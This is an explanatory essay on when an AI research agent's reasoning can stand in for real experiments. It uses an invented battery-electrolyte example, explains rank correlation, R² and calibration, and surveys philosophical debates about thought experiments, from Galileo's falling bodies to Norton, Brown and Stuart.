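# When an AI's internal reasoning can substitute for real experiments

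## What does it mean to put reasoning in place of an experiment?

People usually settle questions about the physical world by experiment, but they have always used reasoning too. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge before they build it, and an experienced chemist can often guess which of two reactions will give more product. AI systems can now reason this way quickly and with little supervision, producing detailed conclusions about things nobody has tested. Whether anyone should rely on such a conclusion depends partly on how the system reached it and partly on what the conclusion is for.

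Suppose an AI system has to choose the electrolyte for a new lithium battery. The electrolyte is the liquid through which ions (charged particles) travel between the battery's two electrodes. The designers have five candidates, A to E, and need one with an ionic conductivity, a measure of how easily ions move through it, of at least 8.5 millisiemens per centimetre. The system can send all five to a robot that mixes and measures them, simulate them on a computer, or choose one by reasoning from what it already knows about salts and solvents, for instance that ions tend to move faster through thinner liquids.

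A system like this is a research agent, which *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines as a system that runs on a large language model, carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. A chatbot that answers questions for a chemist who makes every decision does not qualify. Selecting actions matters here because one of the choices a research agent makes is whether to measure, simulate or just think.

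### What each method takes in from the world

In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, the philosopher Beisbart (2017) gives three conditions that any experiment must meet: someone intervenes on a system, observes that same system, and does both mainly to learn how it reacts. The robot that mixes electrolyte A and passes a current through it meets all three. An astronomer who points a telescope at a star does not, because the astronomer moves the telescope but observes the star. A machine-learning experiment qualifies even though it runs entirely inside a computer, because the researcher changes how a model trains and then observes that model.

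An experiment, then, records how the system reacts. Beisbart adds that the assumptions needed to set up the experiment must not already imply the result, and he calls it over-control when they do. This condition still allows physicists to experiment on systems whose equations they know, as they often do. Someone who measures a flowing liquid because the equations are too hard to solve could run the same experiment without knowing the equations, so the result does not follow from the set-up.

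A simulation fails this test by design. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. For the electrolytes, the natural choice is molecular dynamics, in which the program fills a virtual box with molecules, then repeatedly computes the forces between the atoms and moves each atom a tiny distance. AI agents already attempt this. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can carry out such a study of lithium-battery electrolytes, from building the virtual liquid to interpreting the results.

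A simulation's output can surprise everyone involved, because nobody could have done the arithmetic by hand, but it still follows from the model and the starting values. Beisbart's example is the Michelson–Morley experiment of the 1880s, which looked for the Earth's motion through the "ether" that physicists then believed in. Anyone simulating that experiment would have had to build in an assumption about whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, and that assumption would have determined the result.

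Beisbart accepts that a simulation can still replace an experiment when people know that it reflects the intervention and the reaction faithfully enough for their purpose. The most important part of this condition is that people know the simulation is faithful enough. This knowledge usually comes from validation, which means comparing the model's output with real measurements for the model's intended use.

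The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual steps of a thought experiment: picture a situation, let it run or do something in it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. In an example from the Roman poet Lucretius, someone throws a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. This does not follow, because a space can be finite without having an edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no end.

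A thought experiment provides no new information from the outside world. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Lombrozo contrasts learning by thinking with learning from observation, and finds that both people and language models can learn by thinking. In one everyday example, a driver may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but not connect the two facts until they think about it. Philosophers disagree about whether all thought experiments work this way. John Norton argues that they are all ordinary arguments in picturesque form (the "argument view"), while James Robert Brown argues that a few give direct but fallible insight into laws of nature ("Platonism").

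Outcome prediction means stating what an experiment will show before anyone runs it. Unlike these methods, it is not defined by how the answer is reached. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, give agents the full description of real laboratory experiments, hide the results, and ask them to rank the candidates by measured outcome. The agents may run simulations, search the literature (though not for the study in question) or rely on general chemical knowledge. A prediction can therefore draw on many earlier measurements, but not on the one being predicted.

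Buzzoni argues in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge* that nearly every feature of one of these methods has a counterpart in the others, except that only a real experiment interacts causally with the thing under study. So when an agent reasons about electrolyte A, it relies on past experiments with other liquids. That should work well when known regularities carry over to the new case, and badly when the result depends on something nobody has measured. Agents can do well and badly on the same set of liquids. When Tu and colleagues asked for the conductivity order of ten electrolytes, every agent came close to the measured order, but the agents did no better than chance on the voltage range that eight of those electrolytes withstand.

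### Three uses of a reasoned answer

Suppose the agent reaches the predictions below by reasoning, and the robot would measure the values beside them if it were switched on. All the numbers are invented, and conductivities are in millisiemens per centimetre.

| Electrolyte | Predicted | Measured | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
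| C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The least demanding use of reasoning is to rank the experiments. If there is time to measure only two candidates, the agent sends A and B to the robot. A misses the requirement of 8.5, B meets it, and the project goes ahead. The prediction for A was too high by half, but this did no harm because the decision was based on a measurement. Tu and colleagues note that computation in the laboratory usually narrows the list of candidates, while the answer still comes from the experiment. For this purpose, the reasoning only has to beat a random order by enough to justify the effort. But if nobody ever measures E, at the bottom of the list, the agent has in effect rejected it on reasoning alone.

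That is already acting without the experiment, which requires more of the reasoning. Here the agent orders a tonne of A because it expects a conductivity of 12, and the batteries fall short. Ranking the materials roughly correctly did not help, because the outcome depended on whether A's true conductivity was above or below 8.5. How reliable the reasoning has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a mistake in a desk prototype does far less than one in ten thousand car batteries. Skipping a test can also have a real benefit. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, point out that a researcher who can predict a result accurately need not run that experiment and can save the computing time for uncertain cases. Most machine-learning agents still decide which ideas to keep mainly by running every one, according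 to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

Reporting the answer as a finding is the most demanding use. Suppose the agent writes "electrolyte A has a conductivity of 12" in a paper or a database. A reader will take that for a measurement, build on it, and perhaps feed it to another agent as data, so any error can spread far from anyone who could notice it. The people who act on it later may face stakes that the agent never considered. Ding and colleagues separate whether an agent can finish a research task from whether anyone can verify its claims, and a reported finding has to meet both conditions, so being right is not enough. The same number would have been fairly harmless if the agent had labeled it "predicted, not measured" and attached its reasoning.

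### Rank correlation, R² and calibration

Researchers who measure how good predictions are rely heavily on three quantities, and each bears on these uses differently.

Rank correlation compares the predicted order with the measured order. It is 1 when the two agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random orders. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item. With *n* items and no ties, it equals

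$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the table, A, B, D and E are each one place out and C is correct, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is good enough for choosing what to measure first, but the top candidate was still wrong. A high correlation is also more likely to occur by chance in a short list. Of the 120 possible ways to order five items, 8 score at least 0.8, so a random guess would do as well about one time in fifteen.

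R² is calculated from the values themselves and is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for. The measured conductivities average 7, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10. Their squared distances from the best straight line through a plot of measured against predicted values add up to 3.6. The line accounts for the other 6.4, so R² is 0.64.

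R² doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. The predictions in the table run from 4 to 12 and the measurements only from 5 to 9, so the agent exaggerated the differences between the liquids by a factor of two. Doubling every prediction would make the exaggeration worse but leave R² at exactly 0.64. The table is invented, but *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites work on social-science experiments in which the predicted effects correlated well with the measured ones and were systematically too large.

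Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If an agent says it is 80 percent sure that A meets the requirement, it takes a track record, rather than one measurement, to show whether 80 percent was the right figure. If the agent has made 50 such statements at 80 percent and 40 held up, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 held up, it was right 60 percent of the time, and anyone who skipped a test because of its stated confidence took a 40 percent chance of error instead of the 20 percent they expected. Calibration differs from skill, since a forecaster who says 50 percent before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any toss will land. Calibration is probably the most useful of the three for deciding whether to act without a test, because the agent uses its stated confidence to judge whether a measurement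 is worth making.

All three describe an agent's record over many answers. A reported finding is a claim about one case, and an agent with a good average can still be wrong about that case.

### Cheap reasoning and slow experiments

Buzzoni recalls the physicist Ernst Mach's remark, made more than a century ago, that we experiment in thought "at a low price". AI has lowered the price further. Tu and colleagues tested agents whose average model fees ranged from $0.22 to $65.91 per prediction task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's machine-learning benchmark, the best model cost about $282 per attempt, including computing time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

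Experiments have not become cheaper nearly as fast. Robots help with part of the work. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that mixes electrolytes and measures their conductivity, density and viscosity without a person at the bench. Conductivity can be measured quickly, but testing whether a battery lasts takes longer. The robot in *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) can mix an electrolyte, assemble a small test cell and start the test in about four minutes. Repeatedly charging and discharging the cell then takes about six days, which faster reasoning does not shorten. The team names this long-term testing as the main bottleneck.

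The gap is wider in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a proposed solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saves them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A longer backlog makes it more tempting to accept an answer reached by reasoning without testing it.

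Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine the extreme case of this development, an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They worry that scientists would still want to understand how it did so. A more basic difficulty is that nobody could tell the oracle from a fluent guesser without running a fair number of the experiments. Real agents are much less reliable than the oracle but much better than guessing, so we need to ask what reasoning can establish without a new measurement, and which of its conclusions somebody should check anyway, however good the reasoning looks.

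## Where does the knowledge from a thought experiment come from?

Lucretius's spear led to a conclusion that doesn't follow, but other thought experiments have led to true ones. People seem to learn something about nature from them without measuring anything. Philosophers disagree about how this can happen, and the case they return to most is one Galileo published in *Two New Sciences* in 1638. It takes a minute to follow, most people find it convincing, and its conclusion is very nearly true.

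### Galileo's falling bodies

Galileo's opponents followed Aristotle, who held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Suppose someone ties a musket ball to a cannonball and drops the two together. By Aristotle's rule, the musket ball is slower, so it holds the cannonball back, and the pair falls more slowly than the cannonball would alone. But the pair is heavier than the cannonball, so by the same rule it falls faster. The pair can't fall both slower and faster than the cannonball, so Galileo rejects the rule and concludes that all bodies fall equally fast.

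In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown calls this arguably the most beautiful thought experiment ever devised, and quotes a boast from another of Galileo's books: "Without experiment, I am sure that the effect will happen". Brown points out that in air a cannonball lands before a musket ball released with it, though the gap is far smaller than Aristotle's rule predicts. When the engineer Simon Stevin dropped two balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, about thirty feet onto a plank, the two impacts sounded like one.

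Written out with its unstated assumptions, the first half of Galileo's reasoning goes like this:

1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one. (Aristotle's rule)
2. A slow body tied to a fast one holds it back, so the pair falls at a speed between those of its parts.
3. The pair is a single body, and its weight is the sum of the two weights.
4. So the pair falls faster than the cannonball. (from 1 and 3)
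5. So the pair falls more slowly than the cannonball. (from 1 and 2)

The last two lines contradict each other, so at least one of the three assumptions is false. Galileo rejects Aristotle's rule, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which assumption is false. Grundmann (2015), in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, notes that an Aristotelian could instead deny that the slower ball holds the faster one back. If a flexible rope joins the balls, they plausibly affect each other's speed, but then it is doubtful whether they form one body. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts both that the argument refutes Aristotle and that it could establish Galileo's own law.

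The assumption about in-between speeds has received much attention. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020), which rebuilds the argument in a formal theory of parts and wholes, takes one version of the assumption from David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg. In 2004, Atkinson and Peijnenburg also criticised Galileo on physical grounds, pointing out that bodies do fall at speeds proportional to their weights under some real conditions.

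A thick syrup provides such conditions. A ball sinking through it soon settles to a steady speed, and for balls of the same size that speed is proportional to weight (after subtracting the liquid's buoyancy). Two such balls, with invented weights of 8 and 4 units, might sink at 8 and 4 centimetres per second. If a long thread joins them, the pair weighs 12 units but meets the resistance of two balls, so it sinks at 6 centimetres per second. If they are melted into one larger ball, the resistance is only about a quarter more than for one of the original balls, and the new ball sinks at about 9.5. The joined object is slower than the heavy ball in the first case and faster in the second. There is no contradiction, because the rule holds only for balls of equal size, and neither joined object is a ball of the original size. The assumption that a tied pair is just a heavier body that follows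 the same rule is false here, and nobody could find that out without knowing something about how liquids resist motion.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that even in a vacuum, bodies near the Earth don't all fall at exactly the same rate. One reason is that gravity weakens with height. They conclude that knowledge about the physical world doesn't come from philosophy done before observation. They aren't trying to revive Aristotle's theory of falling bodies.

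### The step to "all bodies fall equally fast"

Even if Aristotle's rule is false, it doesn't follow that everything falls at the same speed. Brown thinks the right answer is "perfectly obvious" by this point, but his own example shows that it can't be deduced by logic alone. Red things might fall faster than blue things, and Galileo's contradiction would never arise, because tying two red things together doesn't make a redder thing.

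The missing assumption is that nothing except weight could affect how fast a body falls. With that added, the rest is a short derivation. Write *v*(*w*) for the speed of a body of weight *w*, and tie together two identical bricks, each of weight *w*. The pair's speed can't lie outside the speeds of its parts, which are both *v*(*w*), so it falls at *v*(*w*) too. But the pair is a body of weight 2*w*, so

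$$v(2w)=v(w).$$

Adding a third brick gives *v*(3*w*) = *v*(*w*) by the same reasoning, and so on for any number of bricks. Any two bodies whose weights are whole multiples of some common unit therefore fall equally fast. If we also assume that a tiny change in weight can't make the speed jump, then all bodies fall equally fast.

The mathematics is fine, but "only weight could matter" is a claim about the world, and it might have been false. Galileo himself once held a rival theory, in which bodies fall through a void at speeds that depend on their density. *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) traces how he used the same thought experiment to defend this theory in the 1590s and a different one in 1638. The density theory passes Galileo's test because two lead balls tied together are no denser than one, and a lead ball tied to a wooden one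 has a density in between. Thinking about tied balls therefore could not have told him whether lead falls faster than wood.

### Brown's case for a priori knowledge of nature

Brown nevertheless holds that Galileo's case gives us a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on the senses. His argument starts from two points: nobody added new data in moving from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, and the colour example shows that the new theory isn't a truth of logic. So we seem to have learned something substantial about the world without observing it.

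The reasoning also generalises. Weight is an "extensive" quantity, meaning it adds up when bodies are joined, as volume does. Temperature is "intensive", so joining two bodies at 50 degrees doesn't make one at 100. Brown argues that a contradiction like Galileo's would defeat any theory on which bodies fall faster the more they have of some extensive quantity, and that this conclusion goes far beyond anything people have experienced. He leaves his readers an exercise about the "fifth force", a proposed correction to gravity under which bodies of different chemical composition would fall at slightly different rates. Galileo's reasoning seems unable to rule this out without measurement, because joining two pieces of aluminium doesn't change their chemical composition.

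Brown starts from mathematics to explain how a priori knowledge of nature is possible. The logician Kurt Gödel believed that mathematicians have something like a perception of sets, which are abstract objects that nobody can see or touch. Brown combines this with a theory of laws due to David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley, on which a law of nature is a relation between properties and not merely a regular pattern of events. In Tooley's version, which Brown prefers, these properties exist outside space and time. Brown reasons that if the mind can perceive some abstract things, it can perhaps perceive laws as well. In his view, someone following Galileo's thought experiment pictures two balls falling and also perceives a law, though this perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

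Grundmann finds several gaps in this argument. A conclusion that uses no new data may still rest on old data. It may also come from a faculty that experience has trained. A hiker can imagine jumping a stream and know whether the jump would succeed, without citing any evidence, because years of jumping have trained their imagination. The comparison with mathematics is also weak. Unlike mathematical truths, the laws of nature could have been different on the theory Brown adopts, so finding out which laws hold requires knowing something about the actual world. And if people could perceive laws, it is odd that physicists have learned so few of them that way.

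Grundmann offers Brown one reply, which is that it is hard to believe everyone who finds Galileo convincing is relying on general knowledge of how the speeds of joined bodies combine. That is fair if "knowledge" means a principle they could state. But many people have plenty of experience of slow things holding back faster ones, for example from walking a reluctant dog.

Brown also has examples from mathematics, meant to show that some thought experiments aren't arguments at all. One is a picture that proves a formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. Draw a staircase of unit squares, with one square in the top row, two in the next, and *n* in the bottom row. A diagonal line cuts off half of an *n*-by-*n* square and leaves half a unit square sticking out on each of the *n* steps, so

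$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n^2}{2}+\frac{n}{2}.$$

The textbook proof uses mathematical induction, which shows that a formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. When Brown shows the picture to mathematicians, about half say they see induction in it and half insist they don't. This is evidence against the claim that the picture is a disguised induction. But the picture can still contain an argument of another kind, and the explanation just given, in terms of areas, is one.

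Brown's most ambitious example concerns the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If it is true, the points of a line can be arranged in an order in which each point has at most countably many before it (no more than there are whole numbers). When two darts are thrown at the line, one lands on a point earlier in this order than the other's, so it has hit the countable set of points that come before the other's. The chance of hitting any given countable set is zero, yet this happens with every pair of throws. Brown, following the mathematician Christopher Freiling, takes this to refute the hypothesis, though he admits that few mathematicians accept the argument. He says that no argument from established premises can have produced the result, since the axioms don't imply it.

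Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, answers that the dart argument relies on unstated extra premises, such as the analogy between a random number and a throw, and that the refutation fails anyway. Once the first dart has landed, the second will almost certainly land later in the special order. The first dart then lies in the countable set of points before the second, but this is not improbable, because nobody had singled out that set when the first dart was thrown.

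### Norton's case that thought experiments are arguments

Norton starts from the idea that pure thought can't create knowledge, except perhaps of logical truths. It can only transform what people already know. For the result to count as knowledge, the transformation has to preserve truth, or at least be likely to, and the only ways Norton knows to do that are deductive and inductive argument. This reasoning leads him to the argument view, which he divides into two theses in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, his reply to Brown.

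According to Thesis 1a, which concerns justification, anyone can rebuild a thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and we should believe its conclusion only as far as that argument supports it. One reason to accept this is empiricism, the view that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Another is that Norton has never found a scientific thought experiment that can't be rebuilt this way, though a single one would refute the thesis. Galileo's thought experiment fits the thesis well because everything it teaches about falling bodies goes in as an assumption, including the assumption that only weight matters.

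In thesis 1b, Norton says that people who carry out a thought experiment are executing an argument, perhaps in shortened form and with some premises left out. He concedes that this is partly a question for psychologists and that a cautious philosopher might stop at 1a. He goes further because thought experiments never seem to reach conclusions that arguments can't. This suggests that people are using arguments, just as we'd suspect a clairvoyant of having an old school yearbook if everything the clairvoyant revealed could be read in it.

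Brown replies that being able to rebuild a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that it was one. People can see that one adult is bigger than another. Someone could rebuild every such judgment as a count of molecules and get the right answer each time, but people would still be judging by shape. This is a good objection to 1b, but it doesn't affect 1a, which is the thesis that matters for deciding whether to believe a conclusion.

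Norton's elimination thesis, from 1991, holds that any conclusion reached by a successful scientific thought experiment can also be reached by an argument that contains no thought experiment. Norton argues that a thought experiment always includes some details that make no difference to its conclusion. Galileo, for example, could have used a brick and a pebble instead of the objects he chose. One can delete such details and keep the conclusion, although what remains may be harder to follow.

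The reliability thesis is Norton's most interesting argument because it doesn't depend on empiricism. He argues by elimination that if people can use thought experiments reliably, then those thought experiments must be arguments, in a very broad sense, or must be possible to reconstruct as arguments.

Thought experiments sometimes go wrong, and some pairs even reach opposite results, so readers need a reason to trust a particular one. People would have good reason to believe an oracle whose predictions nearly always came true, even without knowing how it worked. Thought experiments as a class have no such track record, because supporters of almost every theory, true or false, have produced one in its favour. Readers must therefore rely on some mark that shows a particular thought experiment is reliable. Thought experiments circulate as text, and readers judge them by working through that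 text, so neither the author's reputation nor an official list of good ones can serve as the mark.

The remaining possibility is a feature that good thought experiments share. It can't include every detail, because the lift Einstein imagined to compare gravity with acceleration could be made of wood or brass. So a good thought experiment has a fixed structure, with gaps that different content can fill. Norton calls a system of such structures a logic in the most general sense, and a thought experiment that follows a logic is an argument.

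He doubts that thought experiments rely on an exotic logic. Scientists have used them for centuries, and logicians try to write down any form of inference that works, so they have probably captured this one by now.

The same reasoning challenges Brown's view. Even if some people do perceive laws of nature, they need a way to tell perceiving from misperceiving. With eyesight, we learn early that covering one eye impairs depth perception and that dim light impairs nearly everything we see. Norton sees nothing comparable for the perception of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Brown co-wrote, answers that someone drunk or inattentive probably won't intuit much of value. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't help us choose between two sober, attentive people whose intuitions conflict.

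### Stuart's objections to Norton

In *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Michael Stuart (2020) worries that Norton's claim that thought experiments are arguments risks being true by definition. Norton counts something as an argument if any logic can assess it, including one that nobody has invented yet, and an ideal future logic could presumably assess every inference. Stuart also points out that good form isn't enough for knowledge, since nobody learns anything from a flawless inference that starts from a false premise.

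A more serious objection uses Norton's own theory of induction. Suppose a chemist finds that a pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius and infers that all pure bismuth does. That is a good inference. Inferring that all wax melts at 91 degrees because one piece did is a bad inference, even though it has the same form. Norton uses this pair to argue that facts, not form, justify an inductive inference. Samples of a pure element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different substances. But Norton's 2004 paper also requires that people be able to tell whether a thought experiment is a good one "merely by reading its text". If he is right about induction, they can't do this for an inductive thought experiment, because they also have to know the relevant facts. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments*, had already concluded that empiricists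 should judge thought experiments more as they judge laboratory experiments.

Galileo's second step supports this, because someone could read "only weight affects the speed of fall" repeatedly without learning whether it is true.

Stuart also argues that carrying out a thought experiment is separate from drawing a conclusion from it. Einstein imagined moving a wire past a magnet, and then the magnet past the wire. The current is the same, but the physics of the time explained the two cases differently because it distinguished what was really at rest from what was really moving. Einstein decided that it was better to do without absolute rest. Norton reconstructs this as an argument whose first premise is the imagined result. Its later steps generalise from that result, using other examples and the history of failed attempts to detect absolute rest. So, Stuart says, the imagining supplied a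 premise, and the argument came afterwards. Norton could answer that physicists inferred the imagined result from what they already knew about magnets. That seems right in this case, but we would still need to explain how people make such inferences, and a list of premises doesn't do that.

Stuart concludes that Norton's method suits the interpretation of a thought experiment, where someone extends a result to new cases. Other methods are needed to study how people invent thought experiments, how well they carry them out, and what makes someone good at it. Norton then has to give up the elimination thesis and thesis 1b, at least for inductive cases. He can keep a weaker version of 1a, which is probably the most valuable part: when a conclusion extends what was already known, it is worth setting out that step as an argument and looking for the facts it depends on.

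### Other accounts

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that some thought experiments teach scientists about their own concepts. Followers of Aristotle used one idea of speed where physics needs two, average speed and speed at an instant. If one ball rolls down a steep ramp and another rolls down a gentle ramp of the same height, the ball on the steep ramp arrives first, so it seems faster. But without friction, both balls are moving equally fast at the bottom. Someone who thinks this through learns to separate the two ideas without new data.

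In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Tamar Szabó Gendler argues for a related view, that reasoning about particular imagined objects can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information could not. On Gendler's account, an Aristotelian has many logically permissible ways out of Galileo's contradiction, and people set these aside by imagining the tied balls and asking how they would expect them to behave. *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment* disputes this by building a version of Galileo's reasoning with no particular objects in it, and finds that this version justifies just as much.

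Norton accepts that thought experiments can change concepts, but points out that arguments can too. Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, is a pure argument, and it overturned the idea that every property defines a set. Norton also asks why the way out that feels natural should be the correct one. The syrup example is a good reason to take this question seriously, because there the objection that a tied pair isn't simply a heavier body sounds like a quibble but is correct.

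Ernst Mach treated thought experiments as a kind of experiment. An experimenter varies the conditions and watches what changes, and a thought experimenter does the same in imagination, drawing on "instinctive knowledge" built up from past experience. Mach's favourite example, which came from Stevin, is a chain draped over a wedge with two frictionless slopes, one steeper than the other. To work out which way the chain will slide, if at all, we can imagine joining its ends with more chain, so that a loop hangs below the wedge. If the closed chain began to slide, it would slide forever, since every position looks like the last, and we feel sure that this can't happen. The added part hangs evenly and pulls equally on both sides, so removing it changes nothing, and the original chain must also have been at rest.

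Roy Sorensen holds a modern version of this view, in which a thought experiment is an experiment that is meant to achieve its purpose "without the benefit of execution". He says real experiments persuade people partly by giving them new information and partly by making them rearrange what they already know, while thought experiments use only the rearranging. Norton replies that imitating an experiment isn't doing one, and that nobody learns about the world by pretending to be in contact with it. If the rearranging is reliable, he asks what makes it so, other than its being good argument. He reads Mach's instinctive knowledge as a stock of premises. Stevin's chain does seem to rest on the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, even if few people who find the chain convincing could say why they believe the premise.

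Nersessian and others draw on cognitive science to argue that people build a mental model of a situation and run it, as an engineer might run a scale model, without putting each step into sentences. For example, when told that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to its right, most people picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this approach one of the most promising, but its defenders still have to explain how a model that isn't made of statements can change someone's belief in a statement.

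Norton is more sympathetic to this account than to the others because he can fit it into his own. He can treat the row of three places as a template that any objects can fill, which makes it a simple logic. The template is reliable only if space really works that way. It fails when three people sit evenly spaced around a circular table, because each can be to the left of the next, all the way round. Picturing a scene vividly doesn't make it possible either. Norton imagines an electric motor turning a generator that powers the motor, with a shiny brass meter showing electricity left over. This is easy to picture, but it violates conservation of energy.

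Pierre Duhem, an early twentieth-century French physicist and historian of physics, is the usual example of someone who rejects thought experiments altogether. On the standard reading, he held that they can't replace real experiments and that scientists should ban them, even from teaching. Buzzoni questions whether Duhem's view was that sweeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a ban is unattractive because thought experiments by Galileo, Newton and Einstein mattered so much to physics. A more direct objection is that a theory that contradicts itself is false whatever the laboratory finds, and we discover the contradiction by reasoning. Duhem's complaint is much stronger against someone who reports the imagined result of an experiment as if the experiment had been carried out.

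### Inspecting the reasoning or relying on the record

These accounts differ on when to trust someone else's reasoning. If Norton is right, we can ask for the premises and inferences and check each one. It doesn't matter who produced them or whether they reflect how the person really reached the answer, because thesis 1a concerns only whether the argument supports the conclusion. Stuart's objection implies that the checker must also know the subject, because a logician who knows no physics could approve every step of the brick derivation and miss the one assumption that needed a test.

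If Brown is right, there may be nothing to inspect. He compares the perception of laws to the skill of chicken-sexers, who can tell male from female day-old chicks by looking but can't say what they see. A farmer can still trust them, because the grown chicks show whether they were right. Mach's and Nersessian's accounts also support, at least in part, judging a reasoner by its track record. If a mind works like an instrument, we can check how it has done on cases with known answers. Norton's view allows this too. He denies only that thought experiments in general have earned such trust, and a particular reasoner might have earned it on a particular kind of question.

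The same choice arises with an AI system. If it derives its prediction for electrolyte A from stated premises, a chemist can check them. If it gives only a number, it is like Norton's oracle, and the case for believing it depends on how often its earlier predictions came true. Those predictions must have been about the same kind of question, since the agents that Tu and colleagues tested did well on conductivity and badly on voltage range.

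## Why have careful thought experiments and calculations been wrong?

A chemist checking the premises behind an AI system's prediction needs some idea of what mistakes to look for. Norton collects cases that help, in which two thought experiments about the same situation look equally good but give opposite answers. At least one must be wrong, and he thinks anyone who trusts thought experiments should be able to find the fault inside the one that failed. He holds real experiments to the same standard. When the physicist Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1921 and reported signs that the Earth moves through the ether, Einstein suggested that tiny temperature differences in the apparatus could have produced them.

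### The rod and the slot

One of Norton's pairs concerns special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. In this theory, a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion than the same object at rest, an effect called the Lorentz contraction. Suppose a rod is cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same length. Far out in space, the rod moves towards the slot at a slant while staying parallel to the plate. Will the rod go through the slot?

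1. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. (special relativity)
2. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, and otherwise the situation is the same with the roles swapped. (symmetry)
3. So, seen from the rod, the slot is shorter than the rod.
4. So the rod can't pass through.

Both views describe one event, so they must agree on whether the rod passes through the slot. It is natural to blame the contraction for the conflict, because if motion never changed anything's length, a rod that fits the slot at rest would fit it from every point of view. Einstein was already resisting a similar attempt to argue the contraction away in 1911.

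The mistake is the symmetry assumption. Observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time, so they disagree about where the two ends of a slanting object are at a given moment, and therefore about its angle. The rod and the slot are parallel when seen from the plate but not from the rod.

Suppose the rod is a metre long and moves at 80 percent of the speed of light, at 45 degrees to the slot. Seen from the plate, the rod is about 73 centimetres long and parallel to the 100-centimetre slot. Seen from the rod, the rod is 100 centimetres long and the slot only about 82, but they are tilted about 28 degrees relative to each other. Whether the rod gets through depends on how far each extends perpendicular to the direction of motion, and motion doesn't change those lengths. They are 51 centimetres for the rod and 71 for the slot from both points of view, so the rod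 passes.

Norton uses this case against Brown. Like Galileo's falling bodies, the faulty version seems to destroy one theory and establish another in a single step, which is how Brown describes the thought experiments that reveal laws of nature. Someone who trusted that impression would have "seen" that moving rods don't shrink. Anyone who knew special relativity could have found the mistake by calculating the angle, without any new measurement. Testing special relativity itself did require measurements.

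### Infinite rotors and spinning disks

In *Thought Experiment Anti-Thought Experiment Pairs*, Norton describes a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. Now double the rotor's radius and halve its rate of turning. It sweeps four times the area, but the air moves at half the speed (Norton shapes the blades to make this so), so the mass per second is 2*m* and the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, the same as before. After *n* doublings the lift is still

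$$2^n m\times\frac{v}{2^n}=mv.$$

If the doubling goes on forever, we end up with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn and still holds up the helicopter. But lift requires moving air, and a rotor that doesn't turn moves none, so it should produce no lift however large it is. Norton argues that the endless doubling doesn't lead to a physically possible machine. Every rotor in the series has a lift of *mv*, but that result doesn't extend to the infinite rotor, which isn't in the series.

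Aristotle made a similar mistake when he argued that an infinite universe couldn't rotate. He imagined an infinitely long line turning about a centre, starting parallel to another infinite line. There is no first angle at which the lines cross, because at any angle above zero they have already crossed somewhere far away. Aristotle concluded that they could never cross, but something can happen without a first moment at which it has happened.

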